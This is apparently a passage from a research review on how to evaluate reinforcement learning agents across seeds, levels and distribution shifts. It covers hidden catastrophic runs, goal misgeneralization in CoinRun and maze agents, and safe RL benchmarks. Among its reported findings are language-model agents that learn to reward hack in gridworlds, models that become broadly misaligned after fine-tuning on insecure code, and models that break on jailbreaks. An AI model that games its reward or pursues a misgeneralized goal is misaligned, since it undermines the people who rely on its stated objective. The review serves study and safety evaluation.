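| Catastrophe rates of the ten policies | Eight at 1%, two at 60% | All at 3% |
| Interquartile mean | 1% | 3% |
| Mean | 12.8% | 3% |
| Mean of the worst two | 60% | 3% |
| Policies above a limit of 5% | 2 of 10 | None |

Algorithm A has the better interquartile mean, but one in five of its policies has a catastrophe rate of 60%. A bootstrap interval gives some warning of this on a single task. Some resamples include the two bad policies three or more times in total, so trimming cannot remove them all, and the interval for A runs from 1% to about 30%. The warning is weaker when the results cover more tasks. If the same thing happens on eight tasks, the interval for the pooled interquartile mean narrows to between 1% and about 5%, but that mean leaves out the failures.

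Trimming can also hide unsafe policies that earn high rewards. A policy that ignores the cost constraint may earn the highest reward of the ten, and an interquartile mean of the rewards would then exclude it.

Agarwal and colleagues designed the interquartile mean to compare algorithms across a suite of games, where nearly trivial and nearly impossible games can distort an average. Discarding those games gives a better picture of the algorithms. Patterson and colleagues accept that use, but they object to using the interquartile mean on the runs of a single task, where it discards failures of the algorithm itself. They observed rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In Cliff World, a few agents learned to jump off the cliff at the start of every episode.

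If tests before deployment reveal which policies are bad, a developer can train ten, discard the two bad ones and deploy one of the others, so the typical good policy is what matters. In the lava grid, however, the flawed policies looked perfect until lava could appear on the edge. Training ten policies and discarding some is also a different algorithm from training one. To evaluate it, a researcher has to repeat the whole procedure several times, as Agarwal and colleagues point out about papers that report the best of several runs.

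A safety study can use the interquartile mean to rank algorithms by reward, as long as it reports failures separately. The simplest way is to publish the reward and cost of every run. Agarwal and colleagues already ask for all individual scores, and ten pairs of numbers fit in a small table. They also recommend performance profiles, which plot the share of runs above each possible score and so keep a group of failed runs visible. The rule for ending episodes also affects these numbers. Patterson and colleagues found that stopping episodes after 200 steps instead of 10,000 made an algorithm look better and much more consistent, because it limited how much stuck runs could lose.

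The worst run is easy to understand, but it tends to look worse as the number of seeds grows, which puts more careful studies at a disadvantage. Comparing two algorithms by their worst runs is therefore fair only if both have the same number of runs. A tolerance interval, which Patterson and colleagues recommend for showing variation between runs, accounts for the number of runs and gives a range that contains a chosen share of all future runs with a chosen confidence. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, it does not shrink to zero width as runs accumulate. With ten runs, the worst observed score is a lower bound for about 74% of future runs at 95% confidence. Raising that share to 90% takes 29 runs.

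An average over the worst part of the distribution is less sensitive to a single run. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the mean of the lowest 25% of scores, but they pool scores from all games and intend it to measure progress on the hardest ones. A safety study should compute it separately for each task. Otherwise, hard tasks will fill the lowest quarter and hide bad runs on easier ones. The study should also rank runs by cost, since those with the lowest reward may not be the dangerous ones.

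For a constrained MDP, the share of runs over budget is the most direct summary. If eight policies average a cost of 10 per episode and two average 60, the overall average is 20, which is within CRAX's budget of 25 even though two of the ten policies exceed it. The main summary in *CRAX* counts the tasks on which each method stayed within budget, so it doesn't show how many of the ten policies did. The share also needs a confidence interval, which is wide with only ten runs. Two failures in ten are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

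## What does a confidence interval over seeds leave out?

A confidence interval reflects only the sources of variation that the researcher resampled. The intervals that Agarwal and colleagues recommend resample training runs on fixed tasks, so they show how much results vary with retraining. If the researcher also resamples test levels, the interval includes variation in which levels the generator produced. Neither kind of interval covers a change to the generator, because none of the resampled data come from the changed version.

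*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared algorithms on two widely used versions of the one-legged hopping robot, one from OpenAI Gym and one from the DeepMind Control Suite, using 30 training seeds and 95% bootstrap intervals. The DeepMind version gives the robot an extra joint, keeps rewards between 0 and 1, and doesn't end the episode when the robot falls. On the Gym version, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment did as well as SAC or better. On the DeepMind version, SAC struggled and the other two earned no reward. The study trained new policies for each version, so it did not test transfer, but the results from 30 seeds on one version still did not predict the ranking on the other.

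### The sources of variation in one score

Generalizability theory, a branch of statistics developed for test scores and ratings, makes the choice of population explicit. Researchers have to state which other conditions they would have accepted as equally good, and the analysis estimates how far the score generalizes to those conditions (*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, 2026). In RL, these conditions are usually other training seeds, other levels from the same generator and other evaluation seeds.

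Reveron-Fonseca applied the theory's standard model to RL. Every trained policy plays every test level several times, and each result is a sum of five parts:

score = mean + seed + level + seed-by-level + noise

The seed effect is how much better or worse one training run does than the others across all levels. The level effect is how much easier or harder one level is for every policy. The seed-by-level effect appears when one run does unusually well or badly on a particular level, for instance because the route it learned is blocked there. Noise is the remaining variation in results when the same weights replay the same level under a new evaluation seed.

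With n_s training seeds, n_m levels and n_r episodes for each pair of policy and level, the variance of the average score is

σ²(seed)/n_s + σ²(level)/n_m + σ²(seed-by-level)/(n_s n_m) + σ²(noise)/(n_s n_m n_r)

Each term shrinks only when a number in its denominator grows, so more training seeds reduce every term except the level term, and more episodes per level reduce only the noise term.

The level term belongs in the formula only if the claim is about new levels, because the tested levels themselves are fixed. The term also cancels when two methods are compared on the same levels and a hard level lowers both scores by the same amount. It doesn't cancel fully if some levels favour one method. For example, if only one of two robots can climb stairs, its lead depends on how many of the test levels have stairs, so a new set of levels could give a different lead.

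### Sixty runs in XLand-MiniGrid

Reveron-Fonseca measured these effects in XLand-MiniGrid, a fast grid-world simulator. The agent has 32 steps to pick up a red ball on a 7 by 7 map, but it sees only a 5 by 5 area in front of it. Reveron-Fonseca trained an LSTM, which carries a memory from step to step, and a network that chose its actions from the current view alone. Both were trained on the same 30 seeds, for 60 runs in total, and the final weights were tested on 64 maps that were not used in training. Reveron-Fonseca then evaluated every policy three more times, with new evaluation seeds, to measure how much of the variation was noise.

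The LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of test episodes and the memory-free network in 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 percentage points (95% interval 20.8 to 29.5). The LSTM was ahead on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other.

How much of the seed-to-seed variation was noise depended on what the study measured:

| Measure of the gap | Share of variation due to evaluation noise | Seeds to detect a 10-point gap | Same, with three evaluations per run |
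|---|---|---|---|
| Final success on the test maps | 25% | 11 | 9 |
| Area under the learning curve | 19% | 3 | 2 |
| Whether the run "acquired" the task | 76% | 93 | 46 |

A run counted as having acquired the task once it reached 75% success in two consecutive checks during training, so a small fluctuation around the threshold could change the result. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the same saved networks with new evaluation seeds, the result changed for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Additional evaluations halve the number of seeds needed to measure acquisition, but reduce the number needed for final success by only two, because most of the variation in final success comes from real differences between runs. The area under the curve needs the fewest seeds, but it combines the speed of learning with the final level, so a 10-point difference in area doesn't mean a 10-point difference in success.

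### More seeds or more maps?

For the memory-free network, the estimated variances were 0.0032 for the seed, 0.0911 for the map, 0.0184 for seed-by-map and 0.1313 for noise. A map variance of 0.0911 means that success rates differ between maps with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. With 64 maps, the map term alone gives a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.0911 / 64) ≈ 0.074

or 7.4 percentage points, regardless of the number of seeds. It takes about 140 maps to bring this part of the margin down to 5 points. The full formula, with one episode for each policy on each map, gives these margins in percentage points:

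| Design | Claim about the tested maps | Claim about new maps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seeds, 64 maps | ±2.7 | ±7.9 |
| 300 seeds, 64 maps | ±0.8 | ±7.4 |
| 30 seeds, 640 maps | ±2.1 | ±3.1 |

Training ten times as many seeds hardly helps a claim about new maps, and it takes far longer than testing the existing policies on more maps. At 4.7 minutes per run, the 270 extra training runs would take about 21 hours on the study's laptop. Playing the 576 extra maps with all 30 policies would take roughly ten minutes at the study's evaluation speed.

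The gap between the two networks has a smaller map term than either score because part of each map's difficulty cancels, but the remainder is still large. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that a margin of 5 points around the gap requires 21 seeds for the fixed test maps and 178 for new maps. These figures imply that the maps alone contribute a margin of about 4.7 points, so it takes many seeds to bring the total just under 5. With the 30 seeds already trained, fewer than 200 maps would have been enough. These variances come from one task and two small networks, so other studies would have to estimate their own.

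### Other sources of variation

Other studies have found different sources of variance to be the largest. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) combined three independent draws of training data with eight training seeds in each of three settings. Retesting a saved network always gave the same score, and the training seed explained at most 10% of the variance. Most of the variance came from the data draw and from differences between runs that neither factor explained. A confidence interval over eight seeds trained on a single draw would have left out the variance from the data draw.

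Measuring two sources of variance properly requires varying them together. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model writes the reward functions for RL agents. The study first fixed one reward function and varied the training seed, then fixed one seed and varied the reward function. In several environments the two shares of the variance added up to more than 100%, because each estimate depended on the value at which the other factor was fixed. Training with every combination of five reward functions and five seeds avoids this problem, but with only one run per combination it cannot separate noise from the interaction between the two factors.

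Consistency between training runs also doesn't imply consistency between episodes. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measured variability over time within a training run, between training runs, and between episodes played by a finished policy. It tested five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per algorithm and environment. SAC and TD3 had the best median scores, and SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training. But the finished policies of both algorithms were relatively unreliable from episode to episode.

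An interval over seeds usually also omits variation from hyperparameters. Researchers often tune them first and then run several seeds with the best setting, so the interval describes retraining with that setting. It doesn't cover chance in the tuning, or how the algorithm performs on a new task without tuning. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) instead treated the choice of setting as part of the algorithm and sampled settings across a range, in about 27,000 training runs on fourteen tasks.

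### A real gap with the wrong explanation

To test whether the LSTM's lead in XLand-MiniGrid could be chance, Reveron-Fonseca randomly flipped the signs of the 30 paired gaps 200,000 times, and no flipped set had an average as extreme as the real one. But this test doesn't show why the LSTM did better. Besides having memory, it was about four times larger than the other network, and it could use its memory to count steps.

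Information about the time helps in this task because the episode ends after 32 steps and the reward for picking up the ball falls with every step, so the same view is worth more at step 3 than at step 30. During training, the network estimates the reward still to come, and without the time it has to average these two cases.

Reveron-Fonseca trained further networks that separate the explanations and tested them on 64 new maps:

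| Network | Success without the time step as an input | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.0% | – |
| LSTM with its memory erased at every step | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| Memory-free network of the LSTM's size | 65.1% | 91.7% |
| Small memory-free network | 61.9% | 90.7% |

Before training these networks, Reveron-Fonseca decided to count memory as the explanation if the LSTM beat an equally large network that was given the time step by at least 15 points. The LSTM's lead was 3.3 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 6.0. On the ten seeds that all the networks shared, the LSTM led the small network by 34 points. Larger size accounted for 9% of that lead, access to the time step for 78%, and anything else about the LSTM for 13%. The size and time comparisons were exploratory, but the effect of the time step was large and had the same sign on all ten seeds.

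More seeds would have reproduced the 25-point gap with a narrower interval, but they would not have corrected the original explanation, because in every run the LSTM could still both remember where it had seen the ball and count steps. The explanation affects what to expect when conditions change. If the LSTM were mainly remembering where it had seen the ball, its lead should be largest on maps where the ball is often out of view. If it is mainly counting steps, its lead should depend on the time limit and on how quickly the reward falls. Reveron-Fonseca expects the effect of counting steps to vary with both.

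### Many episodes on few levels

False replication, or pseudoreplication, means treating observations that share a cause as if they were independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a simulated wireless network that sends a million packets in one run, with one layout and one random seed. The result is "one experimental unit, observed a million times". The paper's rule is to count the units whose conditions were independently redrawn. These are training runs if the claim is about a training algorithm, and levels if it is about how one policy does on new levels.

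The XLand-MiniGrid variances show how large the error can be. Suppose a tester runs one memory-free policy for 10,000 episodes to estimate its success rate on new maps. The map and seed-by-map variances combine for a single policy, because both make its success rate differ from map to map.

| How the tester spends 10,000 episodes | 95% margin for new maps |
|---|---|
| 10 maps, 1,000 episodes on each | ±20.5 points |
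| 1,000 maps, 10 episodes on each | ±2.2 points |
| 10,000 maps, one episode on each | ±1.0 point |

A tester who treated every episode as independent would report a margin of about 1 point in all three cases. With ten maps, the 10,000 episodes give an estimate about as precise as 22 episodes on 22 different maps would.

The same mistake is possible with whole environments. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson and colleagues pool ten runs from each of six environments and get a much narrower interval than for any single environment. The pooled interval is valid for the average over those six environments, but for a claim about other environments of the same kind, the sixty runs give a sample size of only six.

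Six environments may count as even fewer if some are nearly the same. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, warn that a plain average gives extra weight to a domain with many slight variants. Four of their fifteen environments are versions of a pinball game, which would make up over a quarter of a plain average. They instead set the weights using a game between two players, one choosing algorithms that score well and the other choosing environments on which those algorithms score badly. This stops an algorithm from gaining an advantage by doing well in an overrepresented domain, but it doesn't make the fifteen environments a sample of any larger population.

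A narrower confidence interval isn't evidence that the set of environments is representative. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of RL benchmarks, reports that averages were less uncertain over larger sets of environments. But adding near-copies of the existing environments could also narrow the interval, because it adds runs.

### Shift as an unknown bias

None of the terms in the variance formula represents a distribution shift. Suppose a tester measures a failure rate in one set of conditions and wants to know the rate after a shift. The error of the estimate has two parts:

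measured rate − shifted rate = (measured rate − true rate in the test conditions) + (true rate in the test conditions − shifted rate)

Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022), in *Calibrated inference*, use this split for statistical estimates in general. The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of seeds, levels and episodes grows. The second bracket is a fixed difference between two true rates, so it does not depend on those numbers, and testing only in the original conditions provides no estimate of it.

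More data can make a confidence interval a worse guide to the failure rate under distribution shift. Suppose a policy fails in 10% of episodes in the simulator and 13% on the real robot, and a tester runs each simulated episode on a new level. With 100 episodes, the 95% interval for the simulator's failure rate includes 13% about 83% of the time. With 1,000 episodes it does so about 11% of the time, and with 10,000 almost never. The interval narrows around the simulator's 10%, so it excludes the 13% that matters to the robot's owner.

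Independent replication doesn't help if every team uses the same simulator. Jeong and Rothenhäusler point out that studies that copy a biased design will be consistently wrong, so ten laboratories could each train new policies from new seeds and all get the same wrong figure of 10%.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), a study of methods that improve AI agents over repeated rounds, splits the variance of a score into evaluation noise and differences between runs. It calls this split "exact and exhaustive", which is correct for fluctuations in the score when the procedure stays the same. A distribution shift changes the true score itself, so its effect can be large even when both variances are zero, as they would be if every run on the lava grid produced the edge-walking policy.

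### Can researchers sample the shifts?

The bias is unknown only because the tester has no data from the shifted conditions. If researchers draw many environments from a population, an interval can also include the variance between them. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) describes such a design, with separate draws for training, validation and testing. Packer and colleagues trace this kind of evaluation to 2011 work by Whiteson and colleagues on three classic control tasks.

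Jordan and colleagues ran 10,000 trials for each combination of 11 algorithms and 15 simple environments, and randomly perturbed the dynamics in every trial. Their confidence intervals therefore reflect those perturbations, which an ordinary interval over seeds would leave out. They limit their main conclusion to "these environments" and to their own definitions of the algorithms.

Sampling environments works when there is a real population to sample from. For example, a company that wants to use a robot in its 400 warehouses can choose some at random and test the robot there. If it picks the tidy ones near its head office, the bias returns. The sample size is the number of warehouses, not the number of episodes. If success rates differ between warehouses with a standard deviation of 10 points, testing in five gives a margin of error of about 12 points either side of the average, even with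 unlimited episodes in each. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes nearly 100 warehouses. The result applies only to these 400 warehouses. If the company later buys others with a different kind of floor, the robot faces distribution shift again.

RL benchmarks don't meet these conditions, because nobody drew them at random from the tasks people care about. Voelcker and colleagues conclude from the hopping robots that researchers don't even have an agreed description of what a benchmark represents. Patterson and colleagues suggest holding out whole environments, but note that someone who wants to control a physical system usually has no set of similar systems to test on first. Simulators collected from the literature could stand in for those systems, but they wouldn't be a random sample.

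Jeong and Rothenhäusler account for shift using only one dataset. They assume that the shift raises or lowers the probability of each event at random, with no preferred direction. The shift then multiplies the variance of every average by the same factor. They estimate this factor by comparing several analyses of the same data that ought to agree, and widen the interval accordingly. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) describes such intervals as valid on average over both random shifts and sampling.

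Jeong and Rothenhäusler designed the assumption for small errors in data collection, and it suits robots less well. Motors wear out but don't repair themselves, and a real control loop has delay that the simulator lacked, so these shifts have a preferred direction. Their theory also deals with shifts about as small as the sampling error, and they leave shifts of constant size for later work. Most importantly, the model only reweights events that were already possible, so it doesn't cover lava on the edge of the grid.

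## Can differences between training seeds warn of failures under shift?

Comparing policies trained with different seeds can provide evidence about distribution shift that a confidence interval cannot. If the policies score equally well in training but behave differently in changed conditions, training did not determine what a policy does in those conditions. A tester can look for such differences by retraining with new seeds and running every policy on shifted inputs.

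### Equal scores, different solutions

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details such as the seed then determine which model training returns. Other failures occur because a model needs the defect to get the best held-out score. For example, if doctors have drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they suspect, the best-scoring model has to rely on the ink, so every training run should have the same defect. When the procedure is underspecified, a model without the defect would score just as well, and some runs may find one.

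They analyse the effect mathematically in a simple network, f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx). The first-layer weights W are random and stay fixed, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and training adjusts only θ. The network has to learn a linear function from examples. When the network and the dataset are both very large, two networks with independently drawn W have practically the same error on new data from the training distribution, but the functions they compute differ almost as much as that error allows. For either network, adding a certain small vector to every input roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other's. The direction of that vector depends on the network's random weights.

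The analysis uses a displacement chosen to harm one particular network, so it proves that networks with equal scores can differ in this way, but not that ordinary shifts reveal such differences. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence that they can in an experiment with image classifiers. They trained 50 networks of a standard design, ResNet-50, that differed only in the seed. On ordinary test images, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Accuracy varied much less between networks under a change in brightness, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

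Disagreement is an appealing warning sign because a tester can measure it without knowing the right answers. If two classifiers give different answers, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. In the same experiment, pairs of networks disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings. The error rate rose from 24% to 74%. Both rates roughly tripled, so disagreement was a useful warning here.

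Disagreement between networks still failed to reveal many errors. Two networks agreed on about 49% of the ObjectNet photographs, but both could have been right on at most 26%. They therefore gave the same wrong answer on at least 23% of the photographs, which is at least 47% of those on which they agreed.

Two RL policies can take different routes to a goal and both be right, so a tester has to compare outcomes, such as collisions or which object the policy reached, rather than individual actions.

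### A coin in a new place

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied policies that keep their skills under a shift but use them to pursue the wrong goal. They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from failures of capability, such as getting stuck. For example, they trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right, where Cobbe and colleagues had always placed it, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

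During training, "get the coin", "go to the end wall" and "run right" all earn the same reward. To distinguish the last two, the experimenters made the end wall permeable. The agents ran through it in all 114 episodes in which they reached it. Yet their estimates of future reward were highest at the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. The part of each agent that chose actions had therefore learned to run right, while the part that estimated reward had learned to value the wall instead of the coin.

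An agent that ignores the coin may still touch it on the way, so a raw success rate is misleading. Langosco and colleagues measured how often their agents would have hit an invisible coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level did only somewhat better than this baseline. In the follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. According to the study, it is plausible that the difference came only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

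When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agents went for it far more often in the test, and more randomization helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and then trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. It learned to collect coins anywhere. With either change, an agent can lose reward by simply running right. With the 2% mixture, however, the moved coin is no longer outside the training distribution, so the test only makes a rare kind of training level common.

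A little variety in the training levels is not always enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach cheese in the top-right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around that corner. The agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that training for average reward gives little weight to rare levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimizes the policy's worst shortfall from the best attainable result. In its grid-worlds, current methods for doing this resisted goal misgeneralization better than domain randomization did, although they didn't always find the policy that minimizes that shortfall.

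Comparing seeds would not have exposed the CoinRun fault, because agents trained with several different seeds consistently ran past the coin when it was moved. Shah and colleagues explain that which of several equally good solutions training finds depends on random effects, such as the initial weights, and on the inductive bias of the network and algorithm, which is their built-in tendency to learn some solutions more readily than others. Changing the seed changes the random effects but not the inductive bias.

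### Hundreds of agents that differ only in their seed

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apparently because it had learned to seek the color rather than the shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), a much larger study of the same choice, found a more complicated explanation.

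Part of the original result may have arisen because the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a smaller maze in which both objects stay visible. The smaller maze also cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in the training seed, which set the initial weights and the training levels.

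They tested every agent on 1,000 levels for each pair of objects and recorded which object it reached first. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching the same object first on 80% of levels as a full preference. They also measured episode length to check that the agents were still competent. A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object, and a random one needs about 96.

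| Object in training | Agents | Choice in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line, textured background | 100 | Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly prefer the gem |
| Yellow line, textured background | The same 100 | Green line or yellow gem | Many prefer the line, others the gem |
| Yellow line, black background | 100 | Red line or green line | Roughly even split, many without a strong preference |
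| Red line, black background | 100 | Yellow line or red gem | Roughly even split |
| White line, black background | 512 | Yellow line or white gem | One competent agent strongly prefers the gem |

The first two rows describe the same policies. They looked nearly alike when offered a red line, and a tester might have concluded that training reliably produces agents that follow color. But their behavior diverged when they were offered a green line.

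Much of the explanation is that the agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. Training rewards an agent equally for finding the yellow line through either channel. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green channel cannot see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. Among the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, the preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variance in the choice between the gem and the red line. A red line appears in only one channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected agents trained on it to behave alike, but those agents split as well, and the study does not explain why.

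Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for rare behavior by testing 512 agents on 11 pairs of objects each, over about 5.6 million episodes in total. A white line appears in all three color channels, so agents can learn to find it in more ways during training. Agent-439 was the only one to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when both lines had a single primary color. Two agents had no preference between a white line and a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Another had no color preference in any test but performed well in all of them.

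A search through that many measurements will also find some patterns that are due to chance. One agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but by such small margins that the study calls it a statistical artefact. But Agent-439's strong preference, measured over 1,000 levels, is far outside the margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, a study with ten seeds has about a 2% chance of including one.

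Under some shifts, the random seed is not the main influence on behavior. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents to reach objects of various shapes and colors, some of them with a second goal after the first. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. A simple model could largely predict the agents' preferences from what they had trained on, and shape usually mattered more than color. This suggests that much of the behavior comes from the training set-up, which stays the same when the seed changes. But each agent was trained with only one seed. Brown and Young argue that using many similar training sequences serves a similar purpose to using several seeds, but it cannot show how often retraining on the same sequence would produce a different preference.

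### What agreement between seeds can hide

On the lava grid, policies that walk along the edge and policies that steer around the lava get different results only once lava can appear on the edge. If a share a of training runs produces edge-walkers, the chance that K runs are all of one kind is

aᴷ + (1 − a)ᴷ

If a is 0.8, five runs all agree about 33% of the time, and ten runs about 11%. If a is 1, the runs always agree, and every run fails in half its episodes.

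Disagreement between seeds on the new levels shows that training didn't determine the behavior, so the developer has to either add training levels that determine it or test the exact policy that will be deployed. It doesn't show which behavior is right or how often the new conditions will occur. Agreement could mean that training settled on a safe behavior, that all the runs share a fault, or that there were too few runs to include one that behaves differently. A tester can distinguish a safe behavior from a shared fault by measuring the failure rate under the shift, which requires only one policy.

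Additional seeds make such a test more valuable because they show whether its result would hold after retraining. They don't help answer this question without shifted inputs. The comparison also depends on choosing a revealing shift, as the red and green lines showed.

D'Amour and colleagues call their comparison of retrained models only a conservative indicator, since a few seeds do not cover all the solutions that fit the data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, also note that different initial weights do not always produce substantially different models. They trained several image models together and penalized them for relying on the same features. Three of these models gave the same answers to most questions about the images but relied on different parts of them. This method can find solutions that fit the data but that new seeds miss. However,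 ordinary training might never produce some of these solutions, so finding one does not mean a developer is likely to get it.

### Disagreement between language models

Agreement between seeds is harder to interpret for language models, because runs often start from the same pretrained model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They found that failure rates on individual safety-test prompts correlated at 0.984 between models with the same pretrained base and at 0.811 between models whose pretraining used different seeds. Ten fine-tuning seeds on one base model may therefore agree mainly because they share that base. Testing whether the whole training process reliably produces a behavior requires repeating pretraining too, which is usually far too expensive.

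Evidence from narrow fine-tuning is mixed on whether disagreement between seeds warns of failures under shift. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models to write insecure code, using two seeds each, and looked for harmful answers to unrelated prompts. Two models became broadly misaligned on both seeds and three on only one. "Misaligned" here means a statistically significant difference from the same model trained on secure code. All three models that were misaligned on only one seed scored worse than their secure versions on both. For Llama-3.1-70B, the differences were 0.99 and 2.06 points on a 10-point scale, and only the second was significant. Some of the disagreement between seeds may therefore come from the significance threshold rather than from different kinds of behavior.

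*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule in one such fine-tuning task to try to reach different solutions. It found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. If that holds more generally, retraining would mostly reproduce the same fault. Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about RL.

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two methods in which a language-model agent writes notes about finished tasks and consults them later. The model's weights don't change, so repeated runs differ because its outputs are sampled randomly, not because of training seeds. Over three identical runs per setting, the notes increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases. On web-browsing tasks, one method raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points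 when the tasks came in their usual order, which happened to run from easy to hard, but lowered it by 4.5 points when the order was shuffled.

The three runs in the usual order gave some warning, since the 1.5-point gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). They could not reveal the loss because all three used the same helpful order. Ye and colleagues suspect that underspecification is part of the cause. For example, the model wrote notes recommending programming interfaces, although the agent could only use a browser. Clearer instructions and feedback recovered 31% of the lost performance.

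## Do safety constraints met in training hold in new environments?

Safe RL methods train a policy to earn reward while keeping its cost within a budget, as a constrained MDP requires. Many of them use a Lagrange multiplier, a number that sets how heavily cost counts against reward. The algorithm raises the multiplier when the measured cost is over the budget and lowers it when the cost is under. These adjustments happen only during training, and the finished policy doesn't check whether it is within the budget.

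Write C(c) for the policy's expected cost on level c. Meeting a budget d then means

Σ p(c) C(c) ≤ d

where p is the distribution of training levels. Suppose d is 25, and a policy has an expected cost of 15 on nine-tenths of the layouts and 100 on the rest, which are crowded. Its average is 23.5, so it meets the budget. If crowded layouts become three times as common, the average rises to 40.5, although the policy behaves exactly as before on every layout. On layouts that the old rule never produced, C(c) is unknown.

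### What the safety benchmarks test

Much of this research uses Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, or the more recent Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues took several of the tasks in CRAX from Safety-Gymnasium. In a typical evaluation for this field, they train a policy on one task, average its cost over 128 episodes of that task, and call it safe if the average is below 25. In one task, the simulator places hazards along a walking robot's path with random gaps, but it uses the same placement rule in training and testing. The result, from ten training seeds, is therefore evidence only about new layouts generated by that rule.

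Their definition of a constrained MDP requires the expected cost to stay within the budget from every starting state. The test measures the average cost over starting states, so a policy can pass it while exceeding the budget from some of them.

A budget can also be so loose that a policy can meet it without caution. In one CRAX task, a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling, which is 1.30 metres high in the easiest version and 1.00 metre in the hardest. Even plain PPO, which ignores costs, stays within the budget in the easiest version, though it exceeds the budget in the hardest version of all eight tasks. Passing the easiest ceiling test therefore doesn't show that a safe RL method has learned to respect ceilings.

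The difficulty levels could be used to test a policy under distribution shift, by training it under the high ceiling, freezing it, and measuring its cost under the low one. In their main comparison, however, Tomilin and colleagues train new policies for each level. In a further experiment, they move policies from easier to harder levels but continue training them there.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an older set of small test environments, includes a "distributional shift" task that does separate training from testing. The agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. It trains on a single layout, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. An agent that repeats the moves it learned walks into the lava. Because the bridge never moved during training, "cross by the bridge" and "cross at this row" earned the same reward.

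*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reused these environments with language models as agents. The models scored badly on the lava task before RL training, but their reward rose steadily during training, and their validation scores rose with it. In another task, where the agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water, smaller models learned to walk into the water during training, so this safety failure arose without any distribution shift. Both the goal and the water end the episode, and every step costs a point, so entering the water quickly scored better than wandering for a long time. In one training run, a 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal instead, but this result was not stable across seeds.

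### Catastrophes after perfect training

Kenton and colleagues tested whether agents avoid a familiar danger on new levels. Their training and test levels were separate samples from the same distribution, so this was a held-out test. They used two versions of the lava grid, one where the agent sees the whole map and one where it starts with a view of 3 by 3 cells and uncovers the rest as it moves. They trained DQN agents to convergence on their training grids, then counted how often the agents reached the goal or stepped into lava on new grids.

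The agents never solved all the new grids, and when they failed, they often walked into the lava instead of running out of time. Seeing the whole map helped them reach more goals but barely changed the number of catastrophes.

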